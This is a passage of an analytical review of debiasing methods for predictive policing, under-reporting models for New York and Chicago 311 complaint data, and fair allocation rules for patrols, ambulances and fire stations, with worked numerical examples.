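Filtering can also mean removing whole columns of data instead of reweighting rows. Einarsson, Oestmo and colleagues (2024) tried this in *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management*, using ResourceRouter, software that the US company SoundThinking sells to police departments to direct patrols. SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter, built ResourceRouter on HunchLab, which it had acquired. Two of the paper's five authors, Oestmo and Wollman, work for SoundThinking.

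ResourceRouter divides a city into squares 250 metres wide and forecasts crime in each square for each police shift. It has about 150 inputs, which cover past crime, the season, the weather and features of the neighbourhood. Einarsson and colleagues tested the models of four police agencies, which they don't name, using this procedure:

1. Train the model on all inputs and measure how much each one contributes to the forecast.
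2. Measure how closely each input follows the racial or ethnic make-up of the squares.
3. Make a first cut, removing inputs whose correlation with race or ethnicity is above 0.5. (The paper's descriptions disagree about whether an input's contribution also matters at this step.)
4. Retrain the model, then remove any input that exceeds a limit based on its correlation and its contribution together.
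5. Repeat the fourth step until no input exceeds the limit, accuracy has dropped by more than 10%, or five rounds have passed.

The repetition is necessary because removing one input often makes a related one more important. For example, without household income, a model may depend more on rents. Einarsson and colleagues did 2,804 training runs in total, and 114 of the 872 models they started with went through all five rounds.

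The first cut most often removed the share of residents below the poverty line, which was correlated with the Black share of the population. It also often removed the share of rented homes, which was correlated with the white and non-white shares, and median household income, which was correlated with the Hispanic share.

Einarsson and colleagues measured accuracy by how often the model ranked a square that had a crime during the shift above one that did not. Accuracy did not change significantly in any of the four cities.

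This is useful evidence that a forecast can do without data on poverty and income, but weaker evidence that the forecast became fairer. Einarsson and colleagues had added extra census inputs to the standard set so that the method would have more to remove, so some of what they removed may have been surplus already. They think accuracy held up because the remaining inputs carried the same information. If so, as they acknowledge, the model might still send patrols to the same places. Comparing the patrol maps from before and after would test this better than measuring accuracy.

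They also did not correct the recorded crimes that the model predicts. They consider calls for service a suitable stand-in for crimes committed, while accepting that calls depend on people's trust in the police. A model can reproduce a skewed map just as well without household income as with it, and removing income might even make under-reporting harder to correct if income helps predict who calls.

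Einarsson and colleagues argue that a correlation with race is not a good reason to go further and remove crime data. If some neighbourhoods really have more crime, they say, it would be a mistake to ignore the best evidence of it. This is a fair point where the records are reliable, but removing data does not show whether the records are reliable.

### Four corrections in Bristol

Bo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Failing on Bias Mitigation*, compared several corrections on public data from Bristol, England. They predicted recorded crimes per 1,000 residents in the city's 34 wards (local voting areas), using 2,481 rows of data from 2016 to 2022. The inputs included residents' race and religion, local jobs, school absence, free school meals and youth offending.

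For each racial or religious group, they split the wards into those where the group's share of residents was high and those where it was low. The error gap is the difference between the model's average error in the two sets of wards. Bo and colleagues tried to reduce it with four methods:

- Oversampling copied rows from the smaller set of wards.
- Reweighting gave the two sets equal total weight.
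- MixUp created artificial rows by blending pairs of real ones.
- Perturbation added small random changes to copied rows.

They applied each method to four models, one neural network and three based on decision trees, and used two train-test splits. For the first, they trained the models on data from 2016 to 2021 and tested them on 2022, as a real forecaster would have to. For the second, they tested the models on a random fifth of the rows.

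Bo and colleagues' main results cover the gaps for Chinese, Middle Eastern, Christian and Buddhist residents, across 128 combinations of method, model, split and group. They counted a method as effective if it cut the gap by more than 25%. Only nine combinations met that threshold, six with the random split and three in the forecast for 2022. Four of the nine used MixUp, two used oversampling, two used reweighting and one used perturbation.

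Some gaps grew. In the 2022 forecast, perturbation widened the neural network's gap for Chinese residents from 13.2 to 24.4 crimes per 1,000 people.

Bo and colleagues attribute many of the failures to changes over time. Recorded crime fell during the Covid lockdowns, the rules on free school meals changed in 2018, and the census counts race and religion only once a decade. These changes may explain why 2022 was harder to forecast, but they can't be the whole explanation, because 58 of the 64 combinations also fell short with the random split, where the training and test rows came from the same years.

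The cutoff used to group the wards may be part of the problem. It was set halfway between each ethnic group's lowest and highest share of ward residents. Fewer than 1% of residents are Chinese in most wards, but 7.6% are in Central ward, so the "high" set can't have contained many wards. Copying or reweighting so few wards gives a model little new information. The gap may also have as much to do with city-centre crime as with residents' ethnicity.

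Bo and colleagues also retrained the models without any race or religion inputs. For the neural network with the random split, the largest gaps barely changed, going from 13.4 to 13.5 for Chinese residents and from 13.9 to 12.6 for Hindu residents. A few smaller gaps shrank a lot, including the one for white residents, which fell from 2.5 to 0.6, but four of the 12 gaps grew. Bo and colleagues explain that data on jobs and pupils indirectly reflect race and religion, which fits the finding that ResourceRouter could use fewer inputs and remain as accurate.

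The Bristol results are a good reason not to assume that a standard method will work on a new city's data, but they don't show whether any method corrected for under-reporting, because the error gap compares forecasts with recorded crime. If a ward's records miss half its crimes, a model that predicts the halved figure has no measured error. A correction that raised the forecast to the true level would increase the ward's measured error and might well count as a failure.

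### Adding artificial records

MixUp's blended rows are a simple kind of synthetic data. In *Unmasking Algorithmic Bias in Predictive Policing*, Barman and Barman (2026) used a more complex kind, produced by generative adversarial networks, in a simulation of Baltimore and Chicago. In this method, one neural network produces artificial examples and another is trained to tell them from real ones, which pushes the first to imitate the real data more closely.

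Researchers trained one network on the locations of recorded crimes and used it to choose positions for 60 officers. Each officer within 700 feet of a crime had an 85% chance of detecting it. The simulation randomly labelled each crime as Black, white or neither, in proportion to the neighbourhood's racial make-up. A group's detection rate was the share of crimes with its label that officers detected.

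Barman and Barman rebalanced the 2019 data for Baltimore by replacing 30% of the training records with artificial ones, drawn equally from the three groups, and then retrained the network that placed the officers. Before the change, officers detected 3.44% of the crimes labelled Black and 6.70% of those labelled white, a ratio of 0.51. Afterwards, they detected 4.93% and 1.59%, a ratio of 3.11. The gap was about 3.3 percentage points both times, but it reversed direction.

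Barman and Barman conclude that with a fixed number of officers, one group's gain has to be another's loss. That is plausible, but their numbers are too unstable to show how large the effect is. They report four very different ratios for Baltimore in 2019, all before any rebalancing and with what appear to be the same standard settings:

| Part of the study | Black-to-white detection ratio |
|---|---|
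| Monthly average for the year | 15,714 |
| Starting point for rebalancing | 0.513 |
| Test of different patrol distances, at 700 feet | 0.087 |
| Test of different officer numbers, at 60 officers | 0.084 |

A ratio can reach the thousands if officers detect almost no crimes labelled white, because the divisor is then close to zero. Barman and Barman interpret the highest ratio as a near-complete withdrawal of patrols from mostly white areas. But the other three ratios mean that officers detected crimes labelled white more often than those labelled Black. The paper also reports 264 monthly observations, although the cities, years and settings it lists add up to 88.

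If the ratio can vary this much before anyone corrects the data, much of the move from 0.51 to 3.11 could be due to where the officers happened to be placed in one run. The simulation therefore shows only that rebalancing can overshoot, which is unsurprising because Barman and Barman drew equal numbers of artificial records from each group without estimating how many real ones were missing.

A city could also add records in the wrong neighbourhoods. In a separate simulation of Baltimore, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026, *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*) found that some forecasts gave white neighbourhoods the larger average share of officers, unlike forecasts in earlier research on other cities. They treated recorded crime as all crime and applied one reporting rate to the whole city, so their result doesn't show where Baltimore's records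 are incomplete. But it does suggest that assuming which neighbourhoods a forecast will send more officers to is risky. To decide how many records to add, and where, a city would first have to estimate how many incidents go unreported in each neighbourhood.

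## The case for modelling who reports and who does not

An under-reporting model is meant to supply that estimate. It treats the skew in a city's records as the result of two processes, one that produces incidents and one that leads somebody to report them, and it estimates the reporting rate and the true number of incidents together.

The best-developed models use reports of non-emergency problems, such as flooded streets, damaged trees and rats, rather than crime data. Residents of many North American cities send in these reports by phone or app, usually through a service called 311. New York's receives more than three million reports a year. Most of this research comes from Nikhil Garg of Cornell Tech, Emma Pierson of the University of California, Berkeley, and their colleagues. Crime data is harder to correct, because often only the victim can report a crime and no inspector can check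 afterwards whether it happened.

A low count can mean few incidents or few reports. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, proved that data on which incidents people reported and when are not enough to distinguish the two. An under-reporting model therefore needs extra information. Researchers have used repeat reports of the same problem, reports from neighbouring areas, and inspections that no resident asked for.

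### Learning from repeat reports

Duplicate reports can inflate a count of incidents, but Liu and colleagues use them to estimate how readily people in a place report a given kind of problem. The first report establishes that an incident exists, and they then count any further reports made before the city deals with it.

Their model assumes that reports of an incident arrive independently and at random, at a steady average of λ (lambda) a day, which statisticians call a Poisson process. Together with how long an incident lasts, this reporting speed determines the reporting rate. The average wait for the first report is 1/λ days, and if an incident lasts T days,

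chance that nobody reports it = e^(−λT)

If a damaged tree in one district attracts an average of 0.2 reports a day and stays damaged for ten days, the average wait for a first report is five days, and about 14% of damaged trees go unreported. In a district with a third of that reporting rate, the average wait is 15 days, and about 51% go unreported. If each district had 100 damaged trees, the city would know of about 86 in the first and 49 in the second.

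The result depends heavily on how long incidents last. If trees in the slower district stayed damaged for 30 days, only 14% would go unreported there too. When reporting is slow, help for lasting problems is mostly just delayed, but brief ones may never be recorded.

The simplest estimate of the speed is

λ = number of repeat reports ÷ number of days observed

Suppose a city observes three damaged trees for four, six and ten days after each was first reported, and receives one, zero and three further reports. That makes four repeat reports in 20 days of observation, or 0.2 a day. Including the first reports would give seven in 20 days, or 0.35 a day, which is too high because trees with no reports never enter the data.

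The analyst also has to choose the end of the observation period carefully, because always stopping just before the second report would leave no repeats to count. Liu and colleagues proved that the period can depend on the reports received so far, as long as the reporting speed doesn't affect it in any other way. They stopped counting when the city inspected or repaired the tree, or after 100 days, whichever came first.

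They then let the speed vary with the type of problem, the condition of the tree and the neighbourhood. They also added a term for incidents that can produce only one report, for example because a resident wants a tree pruned for private reasons or an official has marked the site as already reported. They estimated that such incidents made up 66% of the total.

This term helps the model fit the data, but it also exposes a weakness, because repeat reports measure reporting speed only for the third of incidents that have them. To estimate how long the other incidents went unreported before their single report, the model has to assume that the same speed applies, and repeat reports can't test that assumption.

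### A threefold gap in New York

Liu and colleagues used 223,416 public requests about street trees made to New York's parks department between June 2017 and June 2020. The department marks duplicates only among requests it inspects, which were 63% of the total. The department, where Bhandaram worked, also supplied anonymised caller details so the researchers could remove repeat calls from the same person. After cleaning, they had 81,638 incidents.

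The raw number of repeat reports would have been a misleading measure of how readily people report. Brooklyn had 1.67 reports per incident and Manhattan had 1.12, but duplicates had much longer to build up in Brooklyn, where the median wait for an inspection was 8.7 days, compared with 2.3 days in Manhattan. Once the model accounted for time and the type of incident, Manhattan had the fastest reporting of the five boroughs and Brooklyn the slowest.

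The table gives the estimated average delay before the first report for a tree of average size.

| Problem | Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard, tree in poor condition, high risk score | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage, tree in poor condition | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Root, sewer or pavement problem, tree in fair condition | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

These are averages for whole boroughs. Liu and colleagues estimated reporting speed for each census tract, an area of about 4,000 people, and found that reports came in three times as fast in downtown Manhattan as in Queens. For incidents that last ten days, a gap of that size could mean that 14% go unreported in one area and 51% in the other.

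No single demographic measure comes close to explaining a threefold gap. Reporting was 5.8% faster for each standard deviation increase in a tract's white share, about 8% faster for the same increase in population density, and about 4% slower for the same increase in the Black share. It was also faster in tracts with higher incomes and more graduates, and slightly faster in those with a higher Hispanic share. Poverty had no clear link to reporting speed. A city that corrected its counts by race or income alone would therefore miss most of the local variation, as the national surveys of crime victims also suggest.

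Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis on 949,352 requests to Chicago's transportation and water departments from 2019 to 2022. People reported open fire hydrants fastest, and reporting speeds again varied widely between neighbourhoods. The effects of density and the Black share of the population were in the same direction as in New York, but those of some other characteristics weren't, so a city can't safely use another city's correction factors.

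Slow reporting is also only part of the delay residents experience. For the most dangerous tree problems, the median time from occurrence to repair was about two days in Manhattan and 14 in Queens. In the first row of the table, reporting times for a serious hazard differ by only about two days, so most of the gap probably arises after somebody reports the problem. In the Bronx, residents reported such problems quickly but the city was slow to fix them. Better estimates of reporting would do little for those residents unless the city also sent crews sooner.

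### Checking the delays against a storm

A storm gives an approximate time for tree damage, which is usually unknown. Tropical Storm Isaias hit New York around midday on 4 August 2020, and the parks department received 15,266 requests that day, compared with about 200 on a usual day. Liu and colleagues compared their model's predicted reporting delays with the time from noon that day to each first report over the next ten days.

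When the incidents were sorted into 30 groups by predicted delay, the average predicted and actual delays had a correlation of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. For individual incidents the correlation was only 0.20, partly because the timing of a single report is largely luck even when the average reporting speed is known exactly. The model is useful for comparing neighbourhoods and types of problem, but not for working out when a particular tree fell.

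They also used the model to predict the time between first and second reports in 2020–2022, after the period they fitted it to. The averages again matched well, and the correlation for individual incidents was 0.21.

Both checks use new data, so they are more convincing than a good fit to the old data. But they cover only incidents that somebody eventually reported, so they support the estimated delays much more strongly than any estimate of how many incidents nobody ever reported.

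The method also requires independent witnesses. It suits potholes and fallen trees, which strangers come across separately, but not bed bugs in a flat, where the people affected are likely to talk to each other. Liu and colleagues think it could work for 911 calls about incidents with several independent witnesses. A street collision might qualify if call-takers link the duplicate calls, but violence inside a home usually wouldn't.

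### Inferring floods that nobody reported

Repeat reports show how fast people report problems, but not which neighbourhoods with no reports have a problem today. Agostini, Pierson and Garg (2024), in *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing*, tried to identify those neighbourhoods from reports nearby, since floods cluster geographically. If residents report flooding in every tract around one with no reports, that tract has probably flooded too.

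Their model gives each census tract a hidden state, flooded or dry, and uses a formula from physics called the Ising model to link neighbours:

chance that a tract is flooded = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2(a + bS)))

Here S is the number of flooded neighbours minus the number of dry ones, a controls how common flooding is, and b controls how closely neighbouring tracts resemble each other. For Hurricane Ida, which hit New York in September 2021, Agostini and colleagues estimated b at 0.15. At that value, each neighbour that is flooded instead of dry multiplies a tract's odds of flooding by about 1.8.

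A flooded tract then produces a report with a probability that depends on its population, income, education, age, white share and home ownership. The model assumes that nobody reports a flood that didn't happen. If the neighbours imply a flood probability of p and the tract's reporting rate is r,

chance of a flood despite no report = p(1 − r) ÷ (p(1 − r) + 1 − p)

Suppose two tracts have no flood reports, and data from neighbouring tracts suggest a 50% chance of flooding in each. If residents report 80% of floods in the first tract and 20% in the second, the lack of reports lowers the chance to 17% in the first but only to 44% in the second. An agency with one inspector available should send that person to the second tract, although the two look identical in the 311 records.

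Since nobody observes which tracts are actually flooded, the computer must estimate this together with the reporting rates. It draws a plausible map of flooded tracts, estimates the reporting rates that fit it, uses those rates to draw a new map, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. A tract's flood probability is the share of maps in which it is flooded.

Agostini and colleagues fitted the model to about the first four hours of reports after Ida, when 177 of the city's 2,221 tracts had reported a flood. They then predicted which tracts would report one in the following days, and 346 did. The AUC score below is the chance that a model ranks a tract that reported above one that didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

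| Model | Predicting later reports after Ida | Finding hidden floods in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting rates differ between tracts | 0.680 | 0.642 |
| Same reporting rate everywhere | 0.682 | 0.520 |
| Share of neighbours that reported | 0.647 | 0.513 |
| Gaussian process, a standard way to smooth a map | 0.629 | 0.501 |

Allowing for under-reporting improved the predictions for Ida, but letting the reporting rate differ between tracts barely changed this score. This is unsurprising because the test measures how well a model predicts reports, and it counts a flooded tract as dry if no resident reports flooding.

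The model with unequal reporting rates did much better in the simulations, which measure what a city wants to know. But Agostini and colleagues generated the simulated floods and reports from that same model, so the result shows that the method works if its assumptions are right, not that real floods and residents fit those assumptions.

### Who would get an inspection

The model is meant to change where inspectors go. Agostini and colleagues imagined an agency with 100 inspections for tracts that had sent no report after Ida. They assigned the inspections to those with the highest flood probabilities under each model.

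With equal reporting rates, the inspections under-served non-white residents and those without a high school degree, relative to their share of the population in the silent tracts, while unequal rates brought the inspections closer to matching the population. For scale, the average New York tract is about 30% white, and 17% of its residents have no high school degree. The pattern was similar for poverty and renting, and for other numbers of inspections up to 200, with some noise at very low numbers.

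This is good evidence that the choice of reporting model can change who gets inspected, even when two models predict later reports equally well. It is weaker evidence that the inspections would have found more floods, because no inspector visited these tracts. Matching the population is also a poor test of need if flooding hits some groups harder than others. The Gaussian process matched the population well too, but Agostini and colleagues point out that its selection of tracts was almost random.

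They also estimated reporting rates from Ida, Hurricane Henri (2021) and Tropical Storm Ophelia (2023) combined. The average rate for white residents was 24% higher than for Black residents, 18% higher than for Hispanic residents and 12% higher than for Asian residents. To combine the storms, they dropped the term that sets the overall level of reporting. The size of these percentages depends on that level, so they indicate the direction of the differences more reliably than their size.

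### Adding inspections that residents didn't ask for

Inspectors can observe conditions directly, but they can't be everywhere. *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) combines a small amount of inspection data with a very large number of reports. It uses a graph neural network, a machine-learning model that links places and bases the estimate for each one partly on its neighbours.

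The reports were 9,615,863 requests to New York's 311 service from 2021 to 2023, covering 139 types of problem. For each type, tract and week, the researchers recorded whether anyone made a report. The ratings came from 1,041,415 government inspections, which covered only five types: street surfaces, parks, rodents, food businesses and consumer complaints.

An inspection helps correct reporting bias only if a report didn't trigger it. New York inspects for rats both in response to complaints and block by block on a schedule, and its data don't show which kind each inspection was. Balachandar and colleagues kept the inspections that took place in the same week as many others in the same tract, since those probably belonged to a scheduled sweep.

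The network gives each tract and each type of problem a list of numbers, which it learns from the data. Multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results gives a predicted inspection rating, where a lower rating means worse conditions. A second formula then predicts reports:

chance of a report = σ(α × rating + θ × tract characteristics)

The function σ converts any number into a probability. The weight α measures how strongly the real condition affects reporting, and the weights θ measure how reporting differs between, for example, rich and poor tracts in the same condition.

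If an inspector has rated a tract for a type of problem, the formula uses that rating. If inspectors have rated only other tracts for that type, it uses the predicted rating, with weights learned from the rated tracts. For the 134 types with no inspections, it uses the predicted rating and the average weights from the five inspected types.

Training reduces a total error, or loss, with four main parts:

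loss = E1 + γ1 × E2 + γ2 × E3 + γ3 × E4

- E1 is the error in predicting reports where there is no inspection rating.
- E2 is the error in predicting reports where there is a rating.
- E3 is the squared difference between predicted and actual ratings.
- E4 is a penalty that stops predicted ratings from becoming extreme in places without inspections.

The researchers chose the weights γ1, γ2 and γ3 by testing the network on data they had held back. E3 ties the network to real conditions. Without any ratings, the network could fit a tract with few reports equally well with good streets or with residents who don't report problems.

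### What the inspections added

Balachandar and colleagues trained the network on 18 months of data and tested it on the next six, repeating this for 13 overlapping periods. Its predicted ratings had a correlation of 0.53 with the inspectors' ratings, compared with 0.10 for a network trained on reports alone. The reports-only network was better at predicting reports, with a correlation of 0.54 compared with 0.24 for the combined network. A city that chose whichever network better predicted next month's complaints would therefore pick the one that was much worse at predicting actual conditions.

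The gain over inspection ratings alone was much narrower. As the researchers removed more ratings from the training data, the combined network kept working for rodents, while the accuracy of the network trained only on ratings fell towards random guessing. For the other four types, reports had little connection with ratings, so adding them made little difference. Even the rodent result may not carry over to other cities. Balachandar and colleagues cite a study of Washington, D.C., that found 311 reports were a poor guide to what rat inspectors discovered.

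Most of the improvement came from inspecting places that residents hadn't complained about. Millions of reports helped only to fill gaps between those inspections, and only for one of five types of problem.

At the same inspection rating, reports were more common in tracts that were denser, richer, better educated, older or whiter, or that had more renters. The average weight was 0.250 for population density, 0.173 for income, 0.159 for the share with a bachelor's degree and 0.093 for the white share. Worse conditions also led to more reports, with a weight of −0.197 on the rating. Complaint counts therefore reflect both housing risk and people's capacity to complain. *Scaling the Queue*, a 2026 paper on New York's complaint system, goes too far when it treats the counts as a measure of capacity alone, citing the earlier work on under-reporting in support.

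The network's main limitation is that only five of the 139 types have inspections: potholes, parks, rats, restaurants and shops. For the other 134, Balachandar and colleagues assume that people report in the same way, on average, as they do for those five. This worked in simulations where they had made reporting similar across types, but without inspections it can't be tested on real reports. They also accept that real reporting is probably more complex than their formula. They suggest crime reporting as a future use, and other researchers have built an under-reporting network for crime forecasts, but police have no equivalent of scheduled rat inspections.

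### When two models disagree about who stays silent

A model that infers something nobody observed depends on its assumptions. Agostini and colleagues' model estimated that denser tracts report floods less, which is odd because more people would see each flood. The model assumes that all tracts are equally likely to flood before it accounts for their neighbours, but a large tract has more ground to flood. It therefore attributed the extra reports from large, thinly populated tracts to a greater willingness to report. The effect disappeared when the researchers divided the city into rectangles of similar size.

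They also had to assume that neighbouring tracts tend to flood together, because the model can't otherwise separate flooding from reporting. This assumption is reasonable for floods but may be much less so for other problems. The resulting reporting rates agreed only weakly with those Liu and colleagues had estimated from repeat reports about trees. Some of the difference could be real, since people may report floods and tree problems at different rates.

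*A Latent Model of Street-Level Urban Flood Prediction Using Open Data* (Qin, Jia and Farzan, 2026) provides a stronger test by a separate team. Their model also gave each stretch of New York street a hidden flood state, but predicted it from rain, tides and the shape of the land. They then compared the predictions with floods detected by sensors, which don't depend on anyone's willingness to call.

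Their model, trained only on public reports, predicted the sensor-detected floods with an AUC of 0.852. A similar network without the hidden state scored 0.608. This is the best evidence so far that separating incidents from reports helps a model predict incidents more accurately. But rain and tides mattered more to the predictions than the features of each street, so part of the high score comes from predicting which days had floods. An agency sending out inspectors also needs to know which streets flooded.

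The model's estimates of who reports were less reassuring, because Qin and colleagues found less reporting in whiter areas, the opposite of what the other three studies found.

| Neighbourhood | Liu and colleagues, trees | Agostini and colleagues, floods | Balachandar and colleagues, five inspected types | Qin and colleagues, floods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More white residents | More reporting | More | More | Less |
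| Higher income | More | More | More | No clear link |
| More renters | More | Less | More | More |

Qin and colleagues suggest that differences in the requests and in the models could explain the conflicting results. But both flood studies used New York's 311 reports from overlapping years, so the choice of model probably explains much of the conflict. If a city used the estimates to correct for unreported floods, it would shift inspections towards areas with fewer white residents under one model and might shift them away under the other. A model that predicts floods well can therefore still be unreliable for identifying which residents don't report them.

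Adding sensor data doesn't always improve a model's predictions. When Qin and colleagues added it to their model's training, the model's score for predicting sensor-detected floods fell from 0.852 to 0.800. They think the cause might be reporting delays, or that the model treats a street as either flooded or dry when floods vary in depth.

Researchers can also check reports against camera images. In *Bayesian Modeling of Zero-Shot Classifications for Urban Flood Detection*, Franchi, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed 926,212 dashboard-camera images taken in New York during a storm on 29 September 2023. An AI model labelled each image as flooded or not, people checked a small sample of the labels, and a spatial model combined the results by tract. Franchi and colleagues found flooded areas, home to 113,738 people, that 311 reports, flood sensors and the city's stormwater maps had all missed.

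The images don't depend on who complains, but most came from ride-share cars, so coverage depends on where people drive. Coverage was good here, with a median of 220 images per tract and fewer than 50 in only about 5% of tracts.

### From estimates to inspections

Liu and colleagues wrote in 2022 that New York's parks department was already using their estimates to inform decisions. The department was considering three changes: ranking problems by when they probably occurred instead of when somebody reported them, giving more resources to neighbourhoods with slow reporting, and sending inspectors there without waiting for a call.

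Later work with the department shows less sign of these changes. In *Redesigning Service Level Agreements*, Liu and Garg (2024) studied the city's public promises to respond to tree problems within a set number of days. Using requests from 2019, they simulated different ways of dividing inspections between boroughs and types of problem. Compared with the city's actual record, a balanced plan reduced the total cost of delays and missed inspections by 19% and inequality between boroughs by 55%. It also beat the city's record on both measures when they tested it on 2021 and 2022. In the current version of the paper, they say that the department hasn't finished redesigning its promises and hasn't used their findings.

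The reporting estimates matter here because that plan measures delay only from when somebody reports a problem, leaving out the time it goes unreported. Compared with the city's actual inspections in 2019, the plan raised Manhattan's share from 7.2% to 9.1%, although people in Manhattan report fastest, and cut the share for Queens slightly, from 39.6% to 38.6%. Liu and Garg note that a city could add the estimated reporting delays if it wanted residents to wait equally long from the time a problem occurs. The best division of inspections might then be quite different.

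Franchi and colleagues were giving the sensor sites suggested by their flood research to the organisation that places New York's flood sensors. New sensors would provide evidence that doesn't depend on residents' reports, which could expose a mistake in the model that would otherwise affect every later estimate.

Chicago instead stopped relying on reports to decide which trees to trim. Its sanitation department used to respond to 311 requests, but found gaps and racial disparities in the service. According to the City of Chicago's *Area Trimming*, crews now inspect every tree in an area and trim those that need it. The city says tree trimming improved by 352% between the second quarter of 2022 and the second quarter of 2023, but gives no breakdown by neighbourhood. Much of the gain may come from crews no longer travelling between scattered requests.

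If a city can inspect everything, it doesn't need to know who reports problems. That is possible for street trees, which stay where they are and can wait for a scheduled visit, but police can't visit every home to find out whether a crime has taken place.

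## The case for putting fairness into the allocation instead

Some researchers leave the records as they are and build fairness into the allocation. They assume that a city will never fully correct its data. The New York models gave conflicting results on whether whiter areas report more floods or fewer, and police have much less to check their estimates against than flood researchers do. A city could instead guarantee each area a minimum level of service and use its records only for the choices the guarantee leaves open. Atlanta applied a rule of this kind when it balanced workloads between zones, although it counted only the calls people made.

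Better data wouldn't remove the need for such a rule. In *New preprint*, a summary of his own paper, the criminologist Wheeler (2018) calls the debate over biased crime reports "a bit of a red herring". He argues that if gunshot sensors replaced reported crime, the hotspots would still be mostly in minority neighbourhoods, and extra patrols there would still stop mostly minority residents. The difficult part is defining "fair". Wheeler adds in *Optimal and Fair Spatial Siting* that once somebody has defined it exactly, a city can adjust an algorithm to suit its aims.

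### Three fair ways to divide ten units

Suppose district A has 60,000 residents, 600 incidents a month and an area of 10 square kilometres. District B has 40,000 residents, 200 incidents a month and an area of 30 square kilometres. The city has ten patrol units and can split a unit between the districts by moving it from shift to shift.

District A has 60% of the residents and 75% of the incidents. Dividing the ten units in proportion to residents gives A six and B four, while dividing them in proportion to incidents gives A 7.5 and B 2.5.

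Equal travel distance requires the square-root law, a rule of thumb for how far the nearest unit has to travel:

average distance ≈ c × √(area ÷ number of free units)

The square root comes from geometry. If a city doubles in both length and width but keeps the same number of units, each unit covers four times the area and travels twice as far. A city therefore needs four times as many units to halve the distance.

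The constant c depends on the streets and on where units wait. If units are scattered at random and travel in straight lines, the chance that no unit is within distance r of a caller is e^(−πr² × units ÷ area). Adding up that chance over all distances gives an average distance to the nearest unit of 0.5 × √(area ÷ units), so c is 0.5. This estimate is rough for a district with only a few units, because it ignores the district's edges.

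If c is the same in both districts, the distances are equal when each unit covers the same area. District A has a quarter of the land, so it gets 2.5 units and B gets 7.5.

| Rule | Units in A | Units in B | Incidents per unit, A and B | Average distance, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal units per resident | 6 | 4 | 100 and 50 | 0.65 and 1.37 km |
| Equal units per incident | 7.5 | 2.5 | 80 and 80 | 0.58 and 1.73 km |
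| Equal travel distance | 2.5 | 7.5 | 240 and 27 | 1.00 and 1.00 km |

Each of these splits is equal in one respect and very unequal in another. The third puts units equally close to every caller, but each unit in A handles nine times as many incidents as each unit in B. A's callers would wait longer, because the law applies only to free units and A's would often be busy. A city that wanted equal response times would have to move some units back to A.

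Equality also increases the total distance travelled. Averaged over all 800 incidents, units travel 0.83 kilometres under the first rule, 0.87 under the second and 1.00 under the third. The shortest possible average comes from placing about 5.9 units in A and 4.1 in B, which is so close to the split by residents only by coincidence.

Only the second rule uses incident records. If A's 600 incidents were a full count and B's 200 were half of the true number, equal units per incident would give A six units and B four, instead of 7.5 and 2.5. The other two splits would stay the same, because the census and the map don't depend on who calls the police. This is an advantage, but it means the city allocates units without considering crime at all.

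In their simulation of Baltimore, Semsar and colleagues scored forecasts on whether areas got equal shares of the officers and on whether each area's share of officers matched its share of crime. No allocation can meet both standards unless crime is also spread equally. In the example, giving each area five units would meet the first standard but not the second.

A 2015 plan for Friuli Venezia Giulia, a region in north-east Italy, includes two kinds of equality by requiring one ambulance for every 60,000 residents or every 350 square kilometres, according to *Supporting Fair and Efficient Emergency Medical Services in a Large Heterogeneous Region* (Da Ros, Di Gaspero and colleagues, 2024). The region's mountains have 155,930 residents on 4,322 square kilometres, so they would get about three ambulances by population and 12 by area. Its five cities would get about seven by population and fewer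 than one by area. For the whole region, the two standards require similar fleets, of about 20 and 23 ambulances, so the choice between them mostly affects where the ambulances are stationed.

### The average caller and the worst-placed one

Ambulance services show this trade-off most clearly, because nearly everyone agrees that a faster ambulance is better. In *Multi-objective optimization of ambulance location in Antofagasta, Chile*, Olivos and Caceres (2022) looked for the best places to station the city's five daytime ambulances. They grouped 11,372 emergency calls from 2015 and 2016 into 600 points and estimated the driving times between those points. They then minimised the average response time while keeping the longest response time under a limit, and repeated this with progressively lower limits.

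| Plan | Average response | Longest response | Calls over 8 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest average | 6.1 minutes | 17.8 minutes | 2.6% |
| Compromise | 6.3 minutes | 11.1 minutes | 6.9% |
| Shortest worst case | 7.1 minutes | 9.8 minutes | 27.5% |

The compromise looks worthwhile because it adds about 14 seconds to the average response time and takes almost seven minutes off the longest. Going further and making the longest response as short as possible would cut it by only about another 80 seconds, while adding another 50 seconds to the average. Doing so would also break the Chilean health ministry's rule that ambulances must arrive within eight minutes in 90% of urban cases.

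All three plans would improve on the city's existing ambulance bases. Olivos and Caceres estimated that at most 67% of responses from those bases met the eight-minute limit. But their model assumes that an ambulance is always free and that there is no traffic, so real response times would be longer. The model's 600 points also come from past calls, so even the plan for the worst-placed caller leaves out any neighbourhood where nobody called.

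A study of wildfire cover in Los Angeles County also found a compromise that barely raised average risk. Pais, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *An interdisciplinary data-science approach to managing natural hazards risk*, combined simulated fires, road travel times, population and house values into a risk score for each place, then moved the county's fire stations in a computer model. A plan that minimised only the worst score made average travel times 4.7% longer than a plan that minimised the average score. A third plan, which balanced the two aims, had almost the same average risk as the plan that minimised the average, and its worst score was 26% lower. No county could move its existing fire stations so freely, but it could apply the same aims when choosing sites for new ones.

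Sometimes a fairer allocation considerably reduces total coverage. Gunnarsson, Björnsdóttir and colleagues (2023), in *Locating helicopter ambulance bases in Iceland*, compared a model that covered as many emergencies as possible with one that also counted the distance to people left uncovered. In one case, the first model put the second of two bases at Sauðárkrókur in the north and left the east largely without cover. Iceland is unlikely to move its existing base in Reykjavík, so the realistic choice for a second base is between Akureyri and Egilsstaðir. Helicopters could reach 94.2% of emergencies within an hour with a second base in Akureyri, but 88.5% with one in Egilsstaðir, which would do more for the underserved east.

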